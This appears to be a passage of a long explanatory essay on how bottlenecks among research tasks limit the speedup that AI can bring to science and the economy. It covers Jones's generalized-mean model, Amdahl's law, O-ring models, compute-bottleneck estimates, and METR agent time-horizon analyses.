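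Scannell and Bosley point out that influential models of drug research, including the one built at Eli Lilly in 2010, leave out these correlations. They treat each stage's success rate as a separate number, so they do not account for how a stricter or better test at one stage changes the success rate of the next.

Their explanation for the drug industry's decline is more speculative. They suggest that the best laboratory models of disease are no longer needed once they have led to good treatments, so research moves to diseases that have only poor models. In the industry's early decades, companies tested few compounds but often observed their effects directly in patients, which has a high predictive validity. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured how average predictive validity changed over time, and Scannell and Bosley say that any estimate of it is at best an educated guess.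 The result about small changes in ρ doesn't depend on this history, though it depends partly on the bell curves, since other distributions gave mostly similar but sometimes different results.

### Where success is cheap to verify

Mathematics with machine-checked proofs comes closest to a field in which only the best attempt matters. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. An invalid proof almost never passes. If an AI system produces a million attempts and only one is valid, the proof assistant finds it, and the failures use only computing time. A test with 99 percent specificity would pass about 10,000 invalid proofs along with the valid one.

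The program cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, or whether the theorem is worth proving. If the statement is false, every attempt to prove it will fail for that same reason, so more attempts will not help.

Agrawal and colleagues assume for simplicity that one test settles whether a candidate works. They also cite Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who says AI suits problems with a vast number of possible combinations, a clear objective, and enough real or simulated data. A drug company can have all three and still not know for years whether its candidate helps patients. The battery team's test is fairly decisive but slow.

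Other fields have no decisive test. A commenter on Mastroianni's post uses research papers at work and needs their methods and data to be reasonably good on average. The commenter's friend, a doctor, complains that the evidence for some very common drugs is weak despite hundreds of papers about them. One of those papers may be excellent, but a doctor who can't tell which one has to rely on the quality of the rest.

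## A general formula and estimates of bottleneck strength

In most research, doing one task better makes up for some of the weakness in another, but not all of it. A 2025 model by Benjamin Jones represents any degree of this compensation with a single number, the bottleneck parameter θ (theta). Amdahl's law is one special case of the model, and the O-ring model is closely related to another.

### Four kinds of average

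In Jones's model, a field progresses at a rate proportional to a *generalized mean* of the outputs of its research tasks. For n equally important tasks with outputs r₁ to rₙ, this is

R = [(r₁^θ + r₂^θ + … + rₙ^θ) / n]^(1/θ)

The value of θ determines the kind of average. The table shows four kinds for two tasks with outputs of 2 and 8, and what happens when the larger output grows.

| θ | Average | 2 and 8 | 2 and 800 | Limit as the larger output grows |
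|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 5 | 401 | None |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 4 | 40 | None |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 3.2 | 3.99 | 4 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The formula is undefined at θ = 0, but it approaches the geometric mean as θ approaches zero. The lower θ is, the closer the average is to the smaller output. For any θ below zero, improving one task while the other stays the same eventually stops helping.

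Jones assumes that θ is below zero and suggests how to guess it for a particular field. If failure at one critical task ruins a whole project, θ is zero or less. If an important task has become vastly easier but the field has hardly sped up, as happened with regression analysis in economics, θ is probably closer to −1. He also cites the economist Bronwyn Hall on particle physics, where computers radically improved some central tasks but people still perform a large share of the important ones.

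### What better machines add

People perform some research tasks and machines perform the rest. "Machines" here means everything from AI systems to microscopes. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money among the tasks so as to progress as fast as possible, taking wages and machine prices as given. Let s_X be the share of the budget that it spends on machines. If the machines suddenly become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

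η = [1 − s_X + s_X × λ^(−b)]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

The number b is close to 0 when θ is just below 0, equals ½ at θ = −1, and approaches 1 as θ goes to minus infinity.

For small improvements, θ makes no difference. Machines that are 1 percent better speed up progress by s_X percent. But as machines improve, the laboratory needs to spend less of its budget on them, so each further improvement matters less. US and international statistics put wages at about two thirds of R&D spending, so Jones often uses one third for s_X. With that share, the formula gives:

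| Improvement in machines (λ) | θ = −∞ | θ = −1 | θ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.43 | 1.68 | 2.15 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 2.18 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 1.5 | 2.25 | No limit |

One third is a generous figure for AI, because the non-wage part of research budgets also pays for buildings, materials and instruments that software cannot replace. If AI performs only half of the machine tasks, even infinitely productive AI speeds up progress by a factor of at most 1.44 at θ = −1.

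As θ approaches zero, the formula becomes η = λ^s_X, which has no ceiling but rises slowly. With a one-third share, machines have to become a thousand times better to speed up progress tenfold, and a million times better to speed it up a hundredfold. A high ceiling can also be of little practical use. At θ = −0.1, the ceiling is about 86, yet machines that are a thousand times better speed up progress by a factor of only 6.4.

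### Amdahl's law at two values of θ

As θ goes to minus infinity, b approaches 1 and Jones's formula becomes

η = 1 / ((1 − s_X) + s_X/λ)

This is Amdahl's law, with the share of spending in place of the share of time and λ in place of the stage speedup. Jones's statement that Amdahl's law corresponds to θ = −1 is also correct, because the two statements describe the same project in different ways.

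Suppose a team completes one project a year, spending four months on data analysis and eight on experiments. If analysis becomes instantaneous, Amdahl's law implies that a project takes eight months, so the team works 1.5 times as fast.

One way to describe this is to count the analyses and the sets of experiments the team completes. Every project needs one of each, so the number of projects equals the smaller count. This is the minimum rule (θ = −∞). If the team still spent only eight months a year on experiments, it would complete one project a year, however many analyses it could do. It completes 1.5 projects a year because it spends the four freed months on more experiments.

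The other way is to average the speeds at which the team does each task. The speed of the whole project is the harmonic mean (θ = −1) of these speeds, weighted by each task's share of the original time. This average already includes the benefit of the free months, so nobody has to move any resources afterwards.

The value of θ therefore does not determine the ceiling until one also knows whether resources can move. If every task keeps its original budget, better machines speed up progress by a factor of [1 − s_X + s_X × λ^θ]^(1/θ), which is Amdahl's formula when θ = −1. With a one-third share and infinitely productive machines, the ceilings are:

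| θ | Resources stay put | Resources move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 1 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| −0.5 | 2.25 | 3.38 |

Moving resources to the remaining tasks multiplies every ceiling by 1.5, because those tasks used to get two thirds of the budget and now get all of it. A laboratory can move money this way if it can hire more people for those tasks, but it may not be able to if they need a rare skill or a telescope already in use every night.

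### The O-ring model and θ = 0

Kremer's product of stage qualities equals their geometric mean raised to the power of the number of stages. In the battery example, the geometric mean of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 is about 0.397, and the team's success rate is its cube, 0.0625. Doubling the quality of every stage would double the geometric mean but multiply the success rate by eight.

The O-ring model thus combines stages as the general formula does at θ = 0, without the ceiling that a lower θ would impose. Improving one stage can still raise output by a factor of at most 1/q, but only because probabilities cannot exceed 1. If stage quality could grow without limit, a good enough design would make up for poor validation under Kremer's formula, but not under the minimum rule.

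### Taking over more tasks or doing them better

AI can get better at the tasks it already does, or it can take over tasks that people do now. Jones's model also covers the two together. If people keep a fraction ρ of their present tasks and machines become infinitely productive at everything else, progress speeds up by a factor of

[ρ × (1 − s_X)]^(−1/b)

With θ = −1 and a one-third share, machines that take over 25 percent of human tasks speed up progress at most 4 times, and machines that take over 90 percent speed it up at most 225 times. The same formula gives very different results for other values of θ:

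| Human tasks taken over | θ = −∞ | θ = −1 | θ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 50% | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 90% | 15 | 225 | 3,375 |

All of these are upper limits. Reaching them would require infinite productivity at every machine task, including those done by microscopes and particle accelerators. They also assume that wages and prices stay the same and that the laboratory can move its money freely. They describe the initial increase in progress per dollar, which may shrink later if discoveries become harder to make.

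When machines do most of the work, finite improvements in their productivity give much smaller gains than infinite ones would. Suppose that machines initially perform half of all tasks and then become 100 times as productive. At θ = −1, if they also take over 90 percent of human tasks, progress speeds up 59 times, compared with 225 times if they were infinitely productive. If they take over 25 percent, progress speeds up 3.4 times instead of 4, because the tasks that people still do limit it almost as much as they would if the machines were infinitely productive.

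Machines can also speed up research by taking over more tasks, even if they don't get any better. In one of Jones's examples, machines do half of the tasks at the start and then take over the rest, with the same average productivity as before. Progress speeds up by a factor of 2.25, the same gain as if the machines had become infinitely productive at their original half. The machines in this example start out about four times as cost-effective as people. If they were only as cost-effective as people, giving them more tasks would not speed up progress.

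Jones uses the model to ask when AI would speed up progress tenfold, a change he calls transformative. At θ = −1, this is impossible until machines have taken over about half of human research tasks. If they have taken over 60 percent, they also need to become roughly 100 times as productive, and if 80 percent, roughly ten times. Even the millions of AI geniuses in a data center that Dario Amodei has imagined would not be transformative in this sense if more than half of human research tasks had to be done outside a computer.

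In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) gave the example of GNoME, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts which materials are stable. It proposed about ten times as many stable materials as people already knew of. Jones found this exciting, but he pointed out that choosing a promising material is often the beginning of a research project, since somebody still has to find out whether it is useful.

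### When doing tasks better is the harder part

In AI research itself, the range of tasks AI can perform may be less of a problem than the computing power needed to run it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a company with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of computer chips. He defines *capability* as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and *efficiency* as how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency, because he treats excellent work as equivalent to a larger amount of adequate work.

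Suppose the company has 100 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 900, and θ is −1. If AI can perform 25 percent of the tasks, the company gets as much research done as 176 people would without AI. Unlimited chips would raise that only to 178, so the company needs AI that can do more kinds of work. If AI can perform 90 percent of the tasks, the company does the work of 1,000 people, and unlimited chips would raise that to 10,000. With the original number of chips, extending AI from 90 to 99 percent of the tasks would add nothing, because the same chips would have to cover more tasks.

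Tadepalli asks whether progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or chips, which he calls a software intelligence explosion. Each improvement in AI helps with the next, but improvements also get harder to find. For progress to keep accelerating, every doubling of cumulative research has to more than double both AI's efficiency and the amount of research the company could do with unlimited chips. That amount depends on AI's capability.

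He measures capability with data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which AI fails half the time. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He combines this trend with an estimate of how much research work consists of tasks of each length. For efficiency, he relies mainly on how quickly the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score has fallen.

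Tadepalli's central estimate is that doubling cumulative research brings 3.45 doublings in capability and 1.07 in efficiency. Progress keeps accelerating in 49 percent of his simulations, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent. He says that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate that probability. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments use.

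Tadepalli's result is compatible with Jones's emphasis on breadth. Jones assumes infinitely productive machines when he calculates his upper limits, so the tasks that people still do are the only bottleneck. Tadepalli's company has a limited number of chips, and he estimates that AI is taking over new research tasks quickly.

### An estimate from research teams

The main direct estimate of θ comes from *Decoding Teams* (Jones and Ahmadpoor 2019), a study of scientific papers and patents. Jones and Ahmadpoor gave each researcher an index of individual impact, based on citations and adjusted for the researcher's co-authors. For each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, they then estimated the θ at which a generalized mean of the team members' indices best predicted how often others cited the team's work. According to Jones's later summary, θ appeared to be below zero in every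 field, with a median of about −1.

A θ of −1 means the weaker member of a team matters more. If two researchers with indices of 10 and 2 work together, the harmonic mean predicts an impact of 3.3, compared with 6 for the arithmetic mean. Making the weaker researcher 1 percent better raises the team's impact by about 0.83 percent, compared with 0.17 percent for the stronger one. *Watch out for the weakies!* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, presented the study as evidence for the O-ring model in science, but the study suggests stronger bottlenecks than Kremer's product, under which a 1 percent improvement in either researcher would have the same effect.

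The index predicted the impact of papers and patents that the researchers had not used to construct it, and it did so better than existing measures of individual impact. It was also a better indicator of who becomes a member of the US National Academy of Sciences.

Bonhomme's figures for economists suggest a higher θ. Based on his matched pairs, a harmonic mean would predict a quality of 6.5 for papers that pair a top-type author with a second-type author, and a geometric mean would predict 9.4. The actual average was 10.1, which implies a θ slightly above zero. He measured quality by journal rather than by citations, and he studied a single field, so both results can be right. The difference shows how much an estimate can depend on the field and the measure of success.

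A more serious problem is that both studies compare teams with different members, whereas the question about AI concerns different tasks. Jones acknowledges that his estimate varies the people and not the machines, but argues that the same principles apply. They may not apply closely, because when co-authors share tasks, the stronger one can take over what the weaker one does badly, while a laboratory cannot make up for a broken instrument with better statistics. Conversely, a researcher with few citations may be a student on a modest project, and the project's low impact may have little to do with the student's work.

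Jones proposes a more direct test. Researchers could take a benchmark made up of many small research tasks, vary how well AI or people do some of them, and measure the effect on the final result.

### Estimates from AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well research labor can replace computing power in AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted to them two versions of a production function like Jones's, with research labor and computing power as inputs.

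| Version | Result | Sign of θ |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Labor and computing power are substitutes | Positive |
| "Frontier experiments" | Labor and computing power are complements | Negative |

The second version accounts for the growing size of the most advanced models. If a company has ten times as many chips as before but has to test its ideas on models that need ten times as much computing, it can run no more experiments than before. The baseline version would still count it as having ten times as much of one input. Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models, and we can't tell that from the production data alone.

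A positive θ removes the ceiling on what additional AI researchers can achieve, while the height of the ceiling under a negative θ depends partly on its size. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an online essay, calculates that with θ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up AI software progress by a factor of about 30. At θ = −1 and equal shares for labor and computing power, the maximum speedup would be only a factor of 2. Both figures assume a fixed stock of chips, which is reasonable over a short period because a company cannot turn researchers into chips.

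Whitfill has also acknowledged, in an online discussion, that θ may change over time. If it starts above zero and later turns negative, AI progress could accelerate dramatically for a while and then fizzle out. Estimates from companies with human researchers would not reveal this in advance.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the computing power needed to run experiments, to run AI researchers and to train new models, and lists each as a possible bottleneck alongside human labor and data. A company may have plenty of chips to run AI researchers but too few to test their ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on computing bottlenecks as mixed. It adds that tasks that are hard to automate need not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, because the ceiling they impose rises with every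 task that AI takes over.

### From research to the whole economy

Faster research in one field does not speed up economic growth by the same factor. Jones describes a "double bottleneck" in which slow tasks hold back each field of research and slow fields hold back the economy. If industries producing half of an economy's income become ten times as productive while the rest do not change, total output rises by a factor of only 1.82 at θ = −1, assuming workers and capital stay where they are. Jones thinks health is similar. A person saved from cancer can still die of heart disease, so extending life greatly would require progress against many diseases.

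Bottlenecks also make losses larger than gains. If the same industries became ten times less productive, output would fall by 82 percent. Charles Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the weak links that delay AI's benefits could therefore make its risks arrive sooner. Someone who misused AI to hack the financial system could do great harm by damaging one link.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti 2026), which is labeled preliminary, is the most detailed attempt to quantify economy-wide bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti describe the strength of bottlenecks with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − θ), and set σ to 0.3, so θ is about −2.3. One review of the many studies of how easily machines can replace labor in the economy as a whole finds a mean elasticity of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also note that computers' share of US business income fell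 from about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s to about 3 percent now, despite an enormous increase in computing power. The share would be expected to fall if θ is below zero, because a plentiful input then becomes less valuable.

Jones and Tonetti's analysis of the past also suggests that the breadth of automation matters. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stopped growing in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, the US private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. The estimate depends on when each task was automated, and they got those dates from an OpenAI AI research tool. They call this a "heroic measurement" with good reason. If automation was half as fast as the dates imply, machines need not have improved much faster than people, and the calculation would no longer show that automation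 mattered much.

For the future, they first consider machines that are infinitely productive at tasks earning a third of national income, roughly the share of all cognitive work. With σ = 0.3, output rises by just under 20 percent if workers and capital stay in their current tasks. If all the workers and capital in the automated tasks could move to the remaining ones and be equally productive there, output would rise by almost 80 percent. Not every programmer can become an electrician or a nurse, so the true figure would probably lie in between.

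They then simulate an economy in which research makes machines more productive, better machines take over more tasks, and the additional output pays for more research. Two scenarios differ in how fast machines improve:

| | AI continues past trends | Machines improve as fast as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines over people in annual productivity growth | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
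| Economic growth | About 2% a year now, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% a year at the start, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Outcome | Incomes 13% above the current trend in 2060 | Income becomes infinite around 2060 |

Infinite income means that the equations have broken down and is not a forecast. In the second scenario, it happens only if no essential task needs people forever. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth in both scenarios eventually falls toward 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their tasks. In the first scenario, though, the speed of automation matters much sooner than whether machines will eventually be able to do everything, which makes almost no difference for the next 75 years.

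In the simulations, a single process automates the production of both goods and ideas, a simplification that matters for research. If AI automates research tasks faster than cooking and construction, the feedback from research to better machines would be stronger than in the simulations.

### A reply to the economists

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a blog post about an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, accepts the paper as a study of past automation but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform the economy. The post suggests five changes to the model, but notes that this is much easier than building a better one.

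In the simulations, new ideas raise productivity at all tasks at once, but companies have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding them back, as the startup Capable did when it built its own animal facility. This seems to be the most important objection because it challenges the assumption that weak links improve slowly. It is less convincing for tasks that have stayed slow despite large rewards for speeding them up, such as late-stage clinical trials.

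The post also objects that the model does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas. It therefore cannot represent AI that improves itself while the rest of the economy changes slowly. Tadepalli's model does represent this, and its results are uncertain enough to support either side.

Another objection is that AI may change parameters that Jones and Tonetti took from decades of data. For example, AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, so that each discovery makes the next one easier. The post offers no measurements of this and says the evidence so far is anecdotal.

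It also proposes adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, a digital worker would act much like a machine that can do an unusually wide range of tasks. Adding these workers would speed up automation, as their second scenario does, but would not change how the remaining human tasks limit output.

The last objection is that people often do a task together with AI, whereas in the model either a person or a machine performs each task. A doctor who uses AI to read scans still examines the patient, and may do so better because of what the AI found. If AI makes people better at the tasks that only they can do, the assumed improvement of 0.5 percent a year is too low. That rate ultimately limits growth whenever some tasks always need people.

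## How automating one stage changes the others

In most of the calculations so far, one stage improves and the others stay the same. In practice, automating a stage gives people more time for the stages they still do and changes which results they have to check. An AI system that works through several steps alone can also build on its own mistakes.

### Spending the freed time on quality

Under Amdahl's law, a project ends sooner when a tool frees time. But researchers may prefer to spend that time on the rest of the project. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study what happens if they do. As in Kremer's function, the qualities of the tasks multiply. A worker has a fixed amount of time, H, to divide among n tasks, and a task that gets more time turns out better. In symbols,

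Y = V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, where qᵢ = f(hᵢ) and h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ = H

Y is output, V is the full value, hᵢ is the time the worker spends on task i, and f is a function that rises with that time. A machine that takes over a task does it at a fixed quality, m, and uses none of the worker's time, so the worker divides their total time, H, among the remaining tasks.

Suppose output is the product of the quality of four tasks, and the quality of each task equals the share of time the worker spends on it. Without machines, the worker does best by spending a quarter of the time on each task, which gives an output of 0.25⁴, or 1/256 of full value. If a machine does one task with quality m, the worker can spend a third of the time on each of the other three, and output is m × (1/3)³ = m/27. That is more than 1/256 whenever m is above 27/256, or about 0.105, so a machine can raise output even if its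 quality is less than half the worker's original 0.25.

A machine that matches the worker's 0.25 multiplies the value of each project by 2.37 if the worker spends the freed quarter of the time on the rest of the project. If the worker finishes early instead, the machine allows only 1.33 times as many projects, each worth the same as before.

Gans and Goldfarb show that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so comparing the worker with the machine task by task is not enough to decide which tasks to automate. The table continues the example with machines of quality 0.5, a full value of 1,000, and a cost of 30 per machine.

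| Tasks automated | Worker's quality at each remaining task | Output | Output minus cost of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 18.5 | −11.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 62.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 125 | 35 |

The first machine adds about 15 to output, the second 44 and the third 62.5. Buying one machine loses money and buying two loses a little, but buying three pays well. The second result is therefore that adoption can come in bundles, even when machines improve gradually. At these prices, the best number of machines jumps from zero to three when their quality passes about 0.455. A laboratory that tried AI tools one at a time might reject each one, even though the whole set would have been worth buying.

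Third, workers can earn more after partial automation because their remaining tasks become more valuable. In the example, 1 percent more of the worker's time adds 0.16 to output with no machines and 0.56 with one machine. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complements, the usual indices of AI exposure, which add up automation risk across tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

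These results depend on how much extra time improves quality. The original example makes quality proportional to time, which is an extreme assumption. Suppose more generally that quality equals the share of time raised to a power β. Setting β = 1 gives the original example, and at β = 0 extra time makes no difference.

| β | Worker's quality with a quarter of the time | Machine quality needed to raise output |
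|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

At β = 0.1, a machine that is more than about 8 percent worse than the worker lowers output. Spending the freed time on improving quality also achieves less at this β than finishing early. With four tasks and a machine as good as the worker, improving quality is the better use of the time only if β is above one third.

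Research stages probably differ a great deal in how much they benefit from extra time. A chemist with an extra month to choose a drug target may avoid a failure years later, and a statistician with more time to look through the data will find more errors. But the battery team's endurance test gives the same result however closely the technicians watch it. The freed time also has to belong to someone who can use it. Software that saves a programmer ten hours a week improves the animal experiments only if the programmer can help with them, or if the laboratory can spend the programmer's salary on someone who can.

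### Fewer checks between adjacent steps

The machines in Gans and Goldfarb's model need no supervision. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the checking that AI output usually needs. It describes work as an ordered sequence of steps, which can be much smaller than the stages of a research project. A person can do a step by hand, or ask AI to do it and check the output. If each request and check takes the person time t and AI succeeds with probability q, the step takes t/q of their time on average, including retries.

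AI can also do several adjacent steps in a row, which Demirer and colleagues call a *chain*. The person checks only the output of the last step, and if anything has gone wrong, AI starts the chain again. The expected human time is

t(last step) / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qᵣ)

where q₁ to qᵣ are AI's success rates on the steps in the chain. This is the restart rule from the battery example, except that only the person's time counts, because the model treats AI's attempts as free. A longer chain fails more often but doesn't need more checks per attempt.

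In one example, a data scientist defines a question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the middle three steps as a chain, and the data scientist would check only the draft.

The order of steps matters because chains can form only between neighbors. Suppose a project has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly, with these figures from Demirer and colleagues, read here as hours:

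| | By hand | One request and check | AI's success rate | Expected time with AI, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier step for AI | 8 | 6 | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| Harder step for AI | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |

Neither an easy step nor a hard step is worth giving to AI on its own. If the project's four steps alternate between easy and hard, the person does everything by hand in 28 hours. If the same four steps are ordered so that the two easy ones are next to each other, chaining those two with AI takes an expected 6/(0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 hours instead of 16, and the total falls to 24.2 hours.

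Gains from better AI can therefore arrive suddenly. When the two easy steps are next to each other, AI isn't worth using until its success rate on them reaches 61 percent, and then it takes over both at once. If they alternate with hard steps, the rate has to reach 75 percent. An earlier version of the paper compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does the background reading, examples and slides in one block of preparation, which AI could do as a chain. Demirer and colleagues point out that handing such work to AI is worth less for a tutor, who does it between exchanges with a student. Automating calculations is likewise worth less for an experimenter who returns to the bench after each one.

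Chaining can even make it worthwhile to give AI a step that people do better. In another of their examples, the first of three steps takes 25 hours by hand and just as long to check, and AI gets it right 95 percent of the time. The second takes 6 hours by hand, and AI gets it right only 30 percent of the time. The third takes 8 hours by hand or 4 to check, and AI gets it right 90 percent of the time. If the person chooses the faster method for each step separately, the total is 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 hours. A chain of all three, checked only at the end, takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 hours. The chain is faster because a person who did the second step by hand would also have to spend 25 hours doing or checking the first.

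That saving relies on the last check catching mistakes from every earlier step. Demirer and colleagues note that a longer chain may take longer to check, but that chaining is still worthwhile if the extra checking takes less work than doing the added step separately. Mistakes that get past the check are a more serious problem for research. A draft report may look fine even though the data behind it come from the wrong patients. Suppose the check wrongly accepts one failed attempt in ten. If a person does the first two steps perfectly and AI does only the third, about 1 percent of accepted results are wrong. In the three-step chain, 74 percent of attempts fail, so 22 percent of accepted results are wrong. Chaining has more than halved the laboratory's working time, but it has also made errors in accepted results about twenty times as common.

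To see whether people use AI in chains, Demirer and colleagues combined a US database of the tasks in each occupation with ratings of which tasks AI could do and Anthropic data on which ones it actually does. For business processes, they took the order of the tasks from a published framework in which practitioners list the activities in sequence. For occupations, they asked a language model to order the tasks and checked that its orderings largely matched records of real work.

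They found that AI does several steps in a row far more often than would happen by chance. Among similar steps in different workflows, AI is also more likely to do those whose neighboring steps it does. And when workflows have the same share of steps that AI could do, AI does fewer of the steps in workflows where those it could do are more scattered.

These findings fit the model, but they may not be due to fewer checks. Neighboring steps often resemble each other, so AI would do them in runs even if every output needed a separate check. The comparison of similar steps in different workflows partly addresses this, but someone who uses AI for one step may just be more willing to use it for the next. The data also show where people use AI but not whether they get more done, and they cover jobs and business processes in general, not research in particular.

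### A constant rate of failure

The length of a useful chain depends on how quickly AI's mistakes accumulate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer for AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps on their own. In his model, an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, with minutes counted by how long a person would need. If T₅₀ is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

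0.5^(t/T₅₀)

T₅₀ is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success. This is the O-ring model with a large number of small subtasks. As with Kremer's waiter, the chance of success does not depend on how finely one divides the work.

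The model also predicts how much shorter tasks have to be for an agent to complete them more reliably. The length it completes with probability p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times T₅₀:

| Success rate | Task length as a fraction of T₅₀ |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 |
| 90% | about 1/7 |
| 99% | about 1/70 |

Ord based his proposal on *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced its measure of task length. METR's researchers timed people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gave the same tasks to AI agents, and fitted a curve to each agent's success rate. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve reaches a given success rate. It is measured in human working time, and the agents usually work several times faster. Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve,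 with one adjustable number instead of two. The time horizon for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 59 minutes at 50 percent success and 15 minutes at 80 percent. The ratio of 0.25 is not far from the 0.322 that a constant failure rate predicts, given how noisy the measurements are.

A later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, fits a constant failure rate much less well. On METR's original set of tasks, it had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). A constant failure rate predicts an 80 percent horizon of 0.322 × 289 = 93 minutes. It also predicts that the model would fail 6 percent of 27-minute tasks, about a third of the actual 20 percent.

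### Why the prediction fails

One possible reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but a third of tasks are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 24 minutes, and the rest are easier, with a half-life of 700 minutes. On 27-minute tasks, the agent succeeds at 46 percent of the hard ones and 97 percent of the easier ones, or 80 percent overall. On 289-minute tasks, it fails at practically all the hard ones and succeeds at 75 percent of the easier ones, or 50 percent overall. These totals match both of Opus 4.5's figures, but many other mixtures would too, so we can't infer the true half-lives from the match.

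METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides direct evidence that difficulty varies this much. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so if GPT-5 had had an even chance on every task, it would have succeeded all six times on only one task in 64.

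Another possible reason is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after a reanalysis of METR's data found a declining one for every model. The reanalysis used a more general formula, in which the chance of success is

0.5^((t/T₅₀)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and falls as tasks get longer when k is below 1. The value of k was around 0.6 for AI models and about 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the formula predicts an 80 percent time horizon of 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. This is closer to the measured 27 minutes than the 93 minutes predicted with k = 1, but still too long. Matching the measurement would require a k of about 0.48. Ord had therefore expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower k than other AI models, but its estimated k was similar to theirs. This puzzled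 him, and he suspected there was too little data on any single model.

METR's data can't easily separate the two explanations, because they compare success on short and long tasks instead of recording when an agent fails within a task. As Ord pointed out in 2025, a mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the failure rate appear to decline even if it is constant within each task, because most of the early failures occur on the hard tasks and mainly the easy ones are left. GPT-5's results make it likely that this mixture explains at least part of the decline.

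If an agent's failure rate really falls during a task, a laboratory should trust it more once it has got through the first few hours. If tasks merely differ in difficulty, the laboratory should find out which kinds the agent can do and give it only those.

The choice of curve matters even more for very reliable work. An agent with a T₅₀ of 289 minutes can complete tasks of about 4 minutes 99 percent of the time if the failure rate is constant, but only tasks of about 15 seconds if k is 0.6. METR's own curve gives a 99 percent time horizon 20 times as long as the formula with k does, according to Ord, and the two fit the data almost equally well. METR does not report 99 percent time horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

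### Newer models and longer tasks

For newer models, time horizons are very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limits of its abilities. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours with that set of tasks are unreliable. A ratio between two time horizons is a poor test of Ord's rule when one of them is this uncertain.

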